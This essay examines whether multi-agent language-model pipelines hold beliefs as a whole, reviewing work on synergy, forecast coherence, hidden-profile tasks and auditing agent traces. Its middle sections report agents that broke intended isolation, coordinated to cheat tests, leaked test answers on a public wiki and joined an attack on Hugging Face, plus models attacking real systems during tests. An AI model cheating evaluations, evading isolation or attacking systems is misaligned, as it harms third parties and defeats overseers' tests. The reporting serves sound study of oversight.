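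Riedl and Rosas's discussion of people working with AI shows how their criterion differs from the definition of a whole-level state. They count it as synergy by definition even when an AI system only draws out what a person already knew, because the information appears only when the two interact. But if the checker knows the battery rule and applies it only when the reader mentions lithium, the rule was already in the checker's state. It was missing only from the checker's behaviour, which is not enough for a whole-level state.

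The guessing game has the same gap. Riedl measured information in the guesses, but an agent's state includes its prompt, which contains all its earlier guesses and every verdict so far. If the verdicts alternate between "too high" and "too low", any agent could predict the next verdict from its own record, even if its current guess carries no information about that verdict. Information that appears to be held only jointly in the guesses may therefore be available to each agent individually.

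### Synergy in a pair of light switches

Synergy measured over the components' complete states would be more relevant. Redundant and unique information are each available from a single component, so only synergy can provide the extra information that a whole-level state requires. If the components' states held no synergistic information about whether this parcel may be sent by air, the pipeline could hardly have a whole-level state about that restriction.

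The argument depends somewhat on how synergy is measured. Suppose the reader encodes a parcel's weight and the checker encodes its destination, so only the two together hold both facts. Williams and Beer's measure may count this as synergy, while Harder and colleagues' measure finds none if the facts are independent. The second result seems better here, since the fact in each component already accounts for what the two hold together.

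Synergy is not sufficient for representation. Many staircases have a switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the pair has exactly one bit of synergy about the lamp. The two positions together also explain why the lamp is on. But they do not represent anything, because the circuit does not use them to keep track of something else and there is nothing for them to get wrong. Riedl makes a similar point about simple reinforcement learners and models of contagion, which show higher-order structure without any sophisticated cognition. Rebbin (2025) warns more generally that researchers often interpret synergy functionally without adequate arguments connecting the statistic to a cognitive process.

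A pipeline can also contain synergy about the relevant fact without using it. Suppose the reader encrypts its finding by flipping the bit for "lithium" whenever a random key is 1, then sends the result to the dispatcher while the checker keeps the key. The encrypted bit and the key together reveal whether the parcel contains lithium, but neither reveals anything about this alone. If no component combines them, the parcel goes by air even when it contains lithium batteries. If the dispatcher gets the key and decrypts the bit, the parcel can go by road, but the dispatcher then has the information by itself.

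In the guessing game, the program that runs each round does the dispatcher's job. No agent has the sum of the ten guesses, but the program computes it and sends every agent the verdict. Rupert could explain the next round from that verdict and each agent's response to it. By contrast, nothing in the conveyor belt with three chutes adds up the results of the votes. If each chute is closed for half of all parcels, independently of the others, knowing whether one chute is closed gives 0.14 bits of information about where a parcel goes, and knowing this for all three gives 0.54. Unlike the light switches, the closed chutes also carry information about something beyond themselves, and they can misrepresent it if the agents have misread the invoice.

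## Testing whether the whole's statements fit together

If a pipeline believes anything as a whole, its statements should fit together at least roughly, as we expect a person's to. Someone who says that a parcel contains lithium batteries and also that it contains no batteries has made a mistake, and we can tell without opening the parcel. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call the rule this person breaks a coherence norm. It requires beliefs held at the same time to be compatible, though it may not determine which one to give up when they conflict.

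Beliefs that come in degrees have a similar requirement. A set of stated probabilities has *coherence* if a single probability distribution could yield them all. The usual argument for requiring coherence, from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, concerns betting. Suppose someone thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the Republican wins an election, and also for one that pays a dollar if the Democrat wins. If one of the two must win, a bookmaker can sell this person both tickets for $1.20 and pay out exactly one dollar. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

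*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) presents the same example with two components. A research component assigns the Republican a 0.6 probability of winning, a forecasting component assigns the Democrat 0.6, and the pipeline reports both. Each number is coherent by itself, as any single probability between 0 and 1 is. The components may have read different polls. But the two numbers are incoherent together, because they sum to 1.2 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot sum to more than 1.

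### The distance to a coherent answer

Kotawala measures incoherence by the distance from the pipeline's answer to the nearest coherent one. For two outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the coherent answers are the pairs that sum to 1, and the one nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). The distance is

√((0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.6 − 0.5)²) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14

This distance is the *compositional residual*, written ε*. With m outcomes, the nearest coherent answer usually comes from taking an equal share of the excess off each probability. As long as this leaves none of them negative,

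ε* = |p₁ + … + pₘ − 1| / √m

In one of Kotawala's cases, four specialists forecast which sector would produce the largest stock-market listing by a US AI start-up in 2026. The options were infrastructure, model labs, applications and something else, and each specialist answered a yes-or-no question about its own sector without seeing the others. Their probabilities summed to 2.50 instead of 1, so the distance is 1.50/√4, or about 0.75, and the repair subtracts about 0.375 from each.

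Kotawala describes the four specialists as well calibrated, but they could not be if their probabilities regularly added up to more than 1, as they do here. Exactly one outcome comes true each time, so calibrated probabilities must add up to 1 on average over many such questions, though they can miss 1 on any particular question.

### When coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole

Kotawala's theorem covers pipelines in which each question has one owner, the component whose answer the pipeline uses. Let M* be the set of all coherent joint answers. Let M⊠ be the set of joint answers in which each component's own part is coherent. Every answer in M* is also in M⊠. The theorem states that coherent components guarantee a coherent whole, whatever they answer, if and only if

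M* = M⊠

In words, the guarantee holds only if the logical connections between different components' questions rule out nothing that the components' own constraints allow.

Suppose the reader outputs the probability that a parcel contains lithium batteries, and the checker outputs the probability that the rule bars it from flying. Each output is coherent on its own if it lies between 0 and 1, so M⊠ is a square. If the rule bars only lithium parcels, the second probability cannot coherently exceed the first, so M* is a triangle. Outputs of 0.3 from the reader and 0.5 from the checker are therefore incoherent together, although each is coherent separately. If the checker instead gave the probability of something logically unrelated to the batteries, such as the addressee being at home, every pair in the square would be coherent.

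If the two sets are the same, an answer whose parts are all coherent is already coherent as a whole. If M* is smaller, M⊠ contains answers that are not in M*. When each component states its own part of such an answer, every component passes but the assembled answer fails. The proof shows that incoherent combinations exist whenever the questions are connected, but not that real models often produce them.

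Averaging the components' answers avoids the problem. Suppose both election components answer both questions, one with 0.6 for the Republican and 0.4 for the Democrat, and the other with the reverse. Taking each answer from the component assigned to that question can give 0.6 and 0.6, while averaging gives 0.5 and 0.5. An average of coherent answers is always coherent because the set of coherent answers is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Averaging also removes the doctrinal paradox, since the three agents' votes become probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent. The drawback is that every component has to answer every question coherently. Four specialists would have to give four times as many answers, most of them on subjects they were not chosen for.

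Similar failures occur when no probabilities are involved. In an example from Heng's *Global Coherence* (2026), three agents record the length of the same beam in metres, millimetres and inches. If the conversion between millimetres and inches uses 25 instead of 25.4, the two agents that share it can convert back and forth without noticing the error. But a length of 1 metre converted to millimetres, then to inches, then back to metres becomes 1.016 metres. Heng also had agents with partial views merge the vocabularies of several databases. In 9 of 40 merges, they left clashes that a program checking the databases in pairs did not detect. A check on the whole network removed the clashes from all nine.

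### How often models fail

To find out how common incoherence is, Kotawala used 469 sets of logically connected forecasting questions. Some sets contained a question and its negation, and others contained two questions together with "A and B" or "A or B". In 67 sets from the prediction market Polymarket, exactly one of several outcomes had to come true. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions, and Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to be coherent across the whole set. Kotawala then chose at random which model's answer to use for each question, repeating this four times per set to produce 1,876 combined sets of answers.

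The combined answers were incoherent in 33% of the sets with "A and B", 43% with "A or B", 66% with a negation, and 94% where exactly one outcome had to come true. The maximum for negations is about 75%, because a quarter of the draws would be expected to give both questions to the same model, so 66% is close to the maximum. These percentages count any distance above zero as incoherent, but many distances were tiny. Among sets with known outcomes, half had a distance of 0.004 or less, and a quarter had a distance above 0.154.

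Using different models accounts for only part of the incoherence. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, between 22% and 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the type of question. A pipeline built from a single model would therefore still be incoherent, but less so.

Kotawala repeated the test on the Polymarket sets with four stronger models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The share of incoherent answers was 97.8%, slightly higher than before, but the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Better models' separate answers apparently disagree less, but they still rarely add up exactly.

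### What incoherence costs

Moving to the nearest coherent answer has a useful geometric property. Let r be the pipeline's answer, r′ the nearest coherent answer, and t the true probabilities. If t is itself coherent, then

‖r′ − t‖² ≤ ‖r − t‖² − (ε*)²

In the election example, suppose the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The squared error of (0.6, 0.6) is 0.10 and that of (0.5, 0.5) is 0.08. The difference, 0.02, equals the squared distance between the two forecasts. The repair improves the answer without using any information about the election, though (0.5, 0.5) is still not a good forecast.

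Kotawala also simulated a bettor who divides a stake among the outcomes in proportion to the pipeline's probabilities. Over 1,770 bets with known results, repairing the probabilities first raised the natural logarithm of the payoff by an average of 0.115, or about 12% more money per bet. On the 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, the gain was 0.168. But the gain fell to 0.006, which could be due to chance, for bettors whose own rules corrected the incoherence.

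This is not the guaranteed loss of a Dutch book, at least when exactly one outcome can win. The bettor divides the stake in proportion to the probabilities, so the shares already add up to 1. Given 0.6 and 0.6, the bettor puts half on each outcome with or without the repair. The repair changes the bets only when the probabilities are unequal. Given 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, proportional division produces shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while Kotawala's repair, which takes the excess off equally, produces about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. For these questions, the simulation therefore compares two ways of removing an excess, and Kotawala's puts more on the favourite. With the stronger models, the gain from repair was 0.107 and could have been chance.

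### Three remedies that fell short

Kotawala tried three ways of getting language models to fix the problem themselves. Giving each specialist five web search results made things slightly worse, raising the average distance over 30 question sets from 0.260 to 0.283. Telling the specialists about the other outcomes lowered it to 0.066, but more than half of the sets still had a distance above 0.05. Asking another model to combine the answers lowered the average over 100 sets from 0.214 to 0.028, but 15 sets stayed above 0.05 and 7 got worse.

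Kotawala counts all of these as failures, which seems too strict for the combining model, since it removed 87% of the average distance. Calculating the nearest coherent answer removed all of it, in about a millisecond per set. But the comparison favours the calculation, as Kotawala acknowledges, because the program received the constraints explicitly, while the models had to work them out from text.

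In a further test, specialists saw the other outcomes, the other specialists' first answers, and the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1. The average distance over 20 sets fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but no set became coherent, possibly because the specialists all corrected at once. If two components both say 0.6 and then see each other's answers, both may change to 0.4, and the total goes from 1.2 to 0.8. Riedl's agents swung between too high and too low in a similar way.

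A planner model with tools, which could consult specialists and then submit all the answers itself, did better. With a strong reasoning model as the planner, none of 200 results was incoherent, but this took nearly seven times as many calls. The planner also had all the probabilities in its own context, so the coherent answer belonged to one component, and Rupert would see no need to posit a state of the whole. The calculated repair gives even less reason to posit one, since subtracting 0.375 from four numbers changes nothing in the specialists that produced them.

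### Coherent statements that leave out the answer

Statements can fit together and still omit what the components jointly know. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If each type is equally likely in both cases, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever connector it has seen. The two reports agree exactly, but they don't show whether the connectors match. That information is synergistic, meaning it can be obtained only by combining the two facts.

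Chu and Shen tested three language models on 60 combinations of an order and a product, with requirements for connector, capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities with a formula gave the right verdict in 44 of the 60 cases for each model, while a reader given the specifications instead got all 60 right. Two of the models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their errors came from sending probabilities instead of facts.

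The agents' probabilities are enough to calculate the exact answer if their evidence is independent once we know the truth. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of having a fault, and three independent sensors, each right 70% of the time, all indicate one. The odds multiply to (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, so the probability of a fault is about 93%. Chu and Shen's formula recovered the exact answer in all 32 cases of this kind for the two models that reported accurately. Averaging the reports guarantees coherence but can lose much of the group's information. In the sensor example, it would give 70%, which is far too low.

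### Hidden profiles

A more direct test of pooling is to give each member of a group some of the facts and see whether the group finds the answer. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced such a task, now called a *hidden profile*. The facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining facts that different members hold separately. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), a summary of 65 studies found that human groups talked much more about shared facts than unshared ones, and were far less likely to find the answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

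Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the task for language models. In one scenario, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that an upstream dam is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, but together they do. The third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway.

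Li and colleagues' benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and the researchers kept each one only if GPT-4.1 agents usually succeeded with all the facts and usually failed with just their own share. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group result, 67.1%, but scored about 98% when a single agent had all the facts.

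People also did badly on the three tasks that the researchers gave to both:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 groups | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half the gap for people and a third for GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1, larger groups tended to gain less from discussion, which raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven.

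The agents' main problem was failing to share what they knew. When every agent had to disclose everything it knew in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. Just telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information got them to only 46.7% on the three tasks used for testing prompts. With a short procedure in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to between 73% and 80% for three models.

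Newer models still have this problem. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on HiddenBench, and they averaged about 26% with ordinary discussion in turns. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the strongest of them, scored 43.1% this way and 95.4% when each agent had all the facts. *Consilience* then added a controller that tracks the agents' disagreement and whether recent messages contain new evidence. The controller may, for example, ask for an unshared fact or bring in the agent that has spoken least. The best version averaged 83%, about 13 points above agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them.

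That last comparison calls for caution because agents in the managed discussion had several rounds to reconsider, and the others had none. The managed scores are also all multiples of 1/45, while the other scores fit 65 tasks with three runs each, so the two sets probably come from different selections of tasks. Still, the gain over ordinary discussion is so large that the difference in tasks probably doesn't explain all of it.

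If the evacuation team agrees on East Town, the team contains the information it needs but fails to use it, like the pipeline whose form had no field for batteries. If the agents instead share everything they know and choose North Hill, each has all the facts in its own context, so their success is evidence of good communication rather than of a state of the whole.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because the agents may have copied one another. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they answer independently and all agree, they are right about 93% of the time, just like the three sensors. If two of them copy the first, they always agree and their statements are just as coherent, but they are right only 70% of the time.

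In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much communication makes agents succeed and fail on the same questions. They built agents from four models and five prompt styles and had them answer questions from five benchmarks, either independently or after seeing other agents' answers. Answering in a chain, where each agent sees all earlier answers, raised the correlation between two agents' correctness by 17.9 percentage points compared with answering independently. A debate in which every agent sees the others' first answers raised it by 11.8 points. Sharing a model family added 10.4 points, and sharing a prompt style added less than one. The figure for model family is hard to interpret, though, because leaving that factor out of the regression hardly affected its fit.

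On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 31.7% of the agents that were right alone became wrong in a chain. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 points, because most agents had been wrong alone and 9.5% of those became right. Someone looking only at accuracy would therefore see almost no effect, and someone counting votes could mistake the copied errors for independent support.

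Disagreement can also make an answer look less reliable than it is. When independent agents solved grade-school maths problems, the wrong answers were scattered, so the leading answer was right more often than its share of the vote suggested. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a system to estimate reliability by comparing the agents' answers after communication with the same agents' independent answers. Given one right and one wrong group answer, it rated the right one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 73% for vote share. Like the single-agent baseline for probes, the independent run is a baseline, showing how much the agents would have agreed without communicating.

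People conform too, but apparently less than language models do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with discussions among three language-model agents on logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. In both, discussion improved on the average member's first answer more often than on the best member's. But the language models followed majorities more, brought up fewer of the choices that only one member had made, and settled on an answer earlier. When exactly one agent started with the right answer, the group scored lower than that agent's initial score in about half of the runs.

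### People are incoherent too

Nobody concludes from people's inconsistencies that they have no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational, which means breaking coherence norms that apply to you, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, from being arational, which means that those norms do not apply to you, as with a toaster. Incoherence alone therefore cannot show that a pipeline is arational, since it might be an irrational believer.

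Single language models can also be incoherent. Without Kotawala's adjustment, a statistical test detected incoherence in three of the four original models, in Llama's case after only 16 question sets. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites a study by Imel and Qi in which agents gave a claim and its negation probabilities that did not add up to 1. If incoherence ruled out beliefs in pipelines, it would also rule them out in many components.

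The comparison with people can defend the view that the whole is a believer only if we already have another reason to think it is one. If a Republican campaign manager gives a Republican win a 60% chance and a Democratic manager gives a Democratic win a 60% chance, they are two coherent people who disagree, and they don't make up a third, irrational person. We attribute contradictory statements to one person because the same person remembers them, acts on them and usually gives one up when somebody points out the conflict. Two components that answer separately and never see each other's numbers do none of this together.

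Hofweber and colleagues add the condition that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. They hold that training a model by rewarding truthful answers can give its states this standard. Rewarding each specialist for its own truthful answers would give the standard to the specialists' states, but not to the assembled forecast. A firm would have a better case for treating 0.6 and 0.6 as one believer's mistake if it trained or rewired the whole pipeline according to whether the combined forecasts came true.

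## Observing and auditing pipelines in use

In a hidden-profile test, researchers know which agent holds which fact because they distributed the facts themselves. An engineer investigating why a pipeline put lithium batteries on a plane has only the *trace*, the record of what each component wrote and did. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) annotates more than 1,600 traces of language-model teams and sorts the failures into fourteen modes.

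Five of the modes are failures to pass on or retain information. An agent may withhold information it has, ignore another agent's input, or fail to ask for information it needs. It may also lose part of the conversation history, or the conversation may start over. The other nine modes include repeating steps, stopping too early and checking the result badly. Withholding is probably the hardest to count, because the trace looks the same whether the reader missed the lithium or registered it in its hidden states but never wrote the word.

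In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave several simulated users an agent each and had the agents share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four of their environments, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. A simple fix to the handoff, requiring agents to read their messages before ordering, rescued some failed food orders. It rescued more than rerunning them did, so luck on a second attempt doesn't explain the whole improvement. Agents sharing a budget instead needed a leader and clear priorities. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that such groups struggle because agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but poorly with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

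Identifying which agent caused a failure is harder than describing the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models read failed runs and name the agent and step responsible. The best scores were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Newer models may well do better, but part of the difficulty comes from defining the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Like replacing one message at a time, this can miss causes that act together. If all three checking agents wrongly deny that a parcel's batteries are lithium, correcting any one of them changes nothing, so no single step meets the definition.

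### Records that many agents share

In some of the largest agent systems of 2026, agents left their findings in a common store, where others could read them hours later. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, each on its own virtual machine. They shared a repository for the proofs and a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work.

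An earlier team of dozens of agents had taken 11 days. Its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated work. The team succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform whose graph links each statement to the smaller statements that agents have split it into. Agents could query the graph for unproved statements that were ready to work on. Anthropic reports that the platform also kept a plain-language description of each statement so that agents could find results to reuse.

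The early failures are decent evidence that the agents relied on the shared record, though Prove2Me also made the proofs faster to compile. The later team's speed is weaker evidence. That team had a newer model and 47 lemmas the first team had already proved, so the comparison doesn't show what the database contributed.

Suppose one agent proves A, another proves B, and a third proves that C follows from A and B. C is then settled, but perhaps no agent has this information, because each has only its own proof in context. The shared record contains all three results, and a program that follows the links between them can report that C is settled. That record is a database, which is itself a module of the pipeline and holds the three results on its own, as the booklet in Hutchins's cockpit holds the speeds. If we counted only the agents as components, no component would have the information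 and it would look like a state of the whole pipeline, although the system would work in exactly the same way.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated, but some of them found a place to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, mostly about how to cheat the tests. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

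Information on this board could outlast the agent that wrote it. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent read that its predecessor had already inspected some source code, and concluded it did not need to inspect the code again. If its written reasoning reflects how it decided, the notes changed what it did.

The agents also pooled observations that none of them could have made alone. Their environments sometimes crashed and restarted, and each agent could see this only in its own. One early guess was that a memory shortage caused the crashes, but it lost support when other agents reported crashes without heavy memory use. Some agents later built logs that automatically recorded when crashes happened.

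Wijk and colleagues found afterwards that the crashes had come in waves, a pattern that nobody could learn from the time of a single crash. In that respect, the reports resembled the bearings in Hutchins's navigation team. But the pattern could affect the agents' plans only if one of them noticed it. One agent announced that the crashes were periodic and told others to prepare for the next wave. Its prediction was wrong, and other agents soon pointed this out. The false belief was in that agent's state and its message, so we can explain what followed without attributing a belief to the group.

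The board's conventions are harder to locate in one place. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox, a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had become too long. The practice then spread. One agent looked into another's mailbox, copied the idea, and ended up with 124 entries in its own. Like the code in the signalling game, the convention belonged to the agents jointly but carried no information about their task.

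Agents could also communicate by staying silent. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. If every agent had read and accepted the proposal, their consent would have been a good candidate for a whole-level state, because one agent's silence is not evidence of whether the others consented. But 40 seconds was probably too short for many of them to have read it. Once the time was up, the waiting agent also represented the supposed consent by itself.

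Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the agents formed a higher-level entity, called the Board, which is not identical with any agent, persists as agents come and go, and prescribes things that agents treat as reasons to act. After promising to take part in an experiment that could end its own run, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." Grinbaum doesn't claim that the Board meets every condition for group agency or that it is irreducible to its members, but does argue that explaining an agent's behaviour from its original task alone will always leave out the assignments, commitments and conventions that came from others. That is correct, but it is no objection to Rupert, because the assignments and commitments reached each agent as messages, and Rupert's explanations include messages.

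According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), another group of agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, posted 18,000 messages to the public German site DSEwiki over six weeks. Some of the messages contained test answers. The agents chose their own names and used 3,700 different ones, so the number of agents is uncertain. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the wiki as a lasting medium in which agents running separately could leave information for later ones. A test answer on a wiki page is a very clear case of the message claim.

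### Explaining a component and explaining a run

An auditor who wants to know why a parcel went by air can ask why the dispatcher wrote "send by air" when it received a particular message, or why the run as a whole ended with batteries on a plane. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods can often answer the first question but not the second.

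Zhu and colleagues' main example is SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among its inputs by averaging how much each input adds to every combination of the others. With the reader, the checker and the dispatcher as the inputs, there are eight combinations, from none of them to all three. The pipeline has no parcel to check without its reader and issues no instructions without its dispatcher. If it works only when all three are present, SHAP gives each component a third of the credit in every run, whatever the component did. They conclude that the method cannot assign credit meaningfully in a chain whose parts depend on one another.

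This is a good objection to removing components, but it does not apply to replacing their messages. A mismatched-message control keeps every component running, so an auditor can still test which message affected the result.

Zhu and colleagues give three further reasons why explaining each component doesn't explain the whole run. First, the explanations come in different forms. A method for images may highlight pixels, a method for text may highlight words, and a log of tool calls lists actions, with no common scale for comparing them. Second, errors tend to surface late. In their example, a mistake in perception at one step limits the reasoning two steps later, influences the choice of tool at the fourth step, and causes a visible failure at the seventh. An auditor who examines only the seventh step may find that the component there worked as it should. Third, a system that serves many users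 at once produces thousands of these explanations, and the auditor has to work out which ones belong to the failed request.

They also say that the behaviour of the whole cannot be reduced to the sum of such explanations, but their examples support a weaker conclusion. If the reader writes "Li-ion" and the switch looks only for "lithium", neither component's explanation is enough by itself, but the two explanations and the message between the components fully explain the accident. The auditor lacks a record of how the steps connect. Zhu and colleagues say that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning, intermediate states and messages, and that no tool yet shows which message an agent misunderstood. They propose testing new methods on systems with deliberate faults, and judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent or diagnose failures.

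The investigation of the OpenAI incident shows what explaining a whole run can involve. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of which were fragments of files. They reconstructed events largely by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To estimate how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered an estimated 90% or slightly more of the agents' activity on the board.

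The investigators could not have read all this themselves in the six days they had, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They often failed to highlight the most important findings, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. So a year after the 14.2% result, tracing a failure through a large collective was still unreliable.

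### Six channels of evidence

An auditor can look for evidence beyond the transcript. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) lists six channels through which people can interpret agents and groups of agents. The examples here apply those channels to the parcel pipeline.

| Channel | What the auditor examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Outputs for chosen inputs | Submit invoices that list "Li-ion cells" and see which parcels fly |
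| Attributional | Which part of the input or the model an output depends on | Change one word of the invoice, or one internal state, and see whether the instruction changes |
| Concept-based | Internal features that each track one concept | Look for a feature in the checker that is active for restricted parcels |
| Mechanistic | The circuit that carries out a computation | Trace how the checker combines the contents with the rule |
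| Agentic | The model's written reasoning and its answers to questions | Ask the dispatcher why it wrote "send by road" |
| Stigmergic | Traces left in a shared environment | Read the files and tool calls that the components left behind |

Biologists use "stigmergy" for coordination through traces in the environment, such as the trails that ants leave for other ants. The stigmergic channel is the only one of the six that Najarro and colleagues regard as unique to collectives. In one simulated society, for example, researchers used the agents' stored memories to work out how news had spread. With the concept-based and mechanistic channels, an auditor examines the inside of one model at a time. An auditor can use the behavioural channel to test the checker alone or the whole pipeline, and can check during a run whether the pipeline's stated probabilities are coherent.

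The agentic channel is the most convenient and the easiest to trust too much. Najarro and colleagues report that models can introspect to a limited extent, but that their stated reasons are unreliable without other evidence. Pierucci and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests at Anthropic in which a misconfiguration gave Claude models access to real systems, although the instructions described a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, even as contrary evidence accumulated. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks, so the stated belief may not have caused them. Anthropic revised its first account and warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning.

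Najarro and colleagues therefore recommend combining several channels. This helps only if the channels are reasonably independent. If the reader logs a false reason for its decision, and the dispatcher has read the log and repeats that reason when asked, the stigmergic channel (the log) and the agentic channel (the dispatcher's answer) will agree even though the reason is false. A probe on the reader's hidden states would be a better check, since it does not depend on what the reader wrote.

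### What remains when the handoff is not text

A latent handoff leaves no readable transcript. If the operator stores the cache, an auditor can later rerun the receiver with a mismatched cache to test whether the original content mattered, but this test does not reveal what that content was.

Probes at the boundary are the most direct substitute, and researchers have tried them on real handoffs. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* applied them to four agents that pass hidden states, and Yang and colleagues probed the planner's states in LatentMAS. However, a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so one trained to detect lithium will not reveal a plan to get around the checker.

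Methods that put activations into words are less limited in this way, and Pierucci and colleagues describe two of them. A *natural-language autoencoder* turns an activation into a written description, then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A good reconstruction means that the words carried most of the information, though perhaps partly through odd phrasing that a human reader would not understand. The Jacobian Lens finds patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the output. Both methods read activations inside one model. The nearest equivalent at a handoff comes from Krojer and colleagues, who match the visual tokens that a vision encoder passes to a language model with words in captions. An autoencoder for one model's hidden states might also work on messages between copies of that model, but a whole cache is a different kind of object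 because it contains keys and values from every layer.

In *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, Seddik and Fard (2026) tried to make the messages themselves easier to read. In their system, three different frozen models (a planner, a refiner and a solver) pass hidden states along a chain. Small trained links convert the states of one model into input for the next. Training normally rewards these links only for the solver's final answer. With this training, messages contained more of the sender's input than of the output it was supposed to produce, and messages about different questions became too similar. An auditor who decoded one would mainly learn what was in the sender's prompt.

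Their method, REST, adds a second training goal, which comes in several versions. One version compares the receiver's predictions when it gets the latent message T with its predictions when it gets the sender's text u. For a target answer of n tokens, v₁ to vₙ, the penalty is

L = (1/n) Σₜ KL( p(· | v₁…vₜ₋₁, u) ‖ p(· | v₁…vₜ₋₁, T) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are the same. Small differences matter because they add up over a long answer. If replacing text with the latent message lowers the receiver's log-probability for a correct answer by 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer becomes e⁻², or about 0.14, times as probable.

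Across seven benchmarks, REST raised the multi-agent system's accuracy by an average of 3.5 points over training on answers alone. Decoding the messages also recovered more of what each agent was meant to say, as given by a text in the training data. These results come from actual handoffs, so they are more relevant to pipelines than the autoencoder results. Recovering the text shows that the message contains it, but the message could also contain other things. Another version of REST penalises messages that reveal the sender's input, which should reduce one kind of extra content.

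Integrity checks test whether the cache that arrives is the one the sender produced. A corrupted cache can mislead the receiver even when the readable text looks normal. In *KVMARK*, the sender uses a secret key and its current input to add a faint pattern to the numbers in its cache. A verifier that can derive the same key checks for the pattern before the receiver uses the cache.

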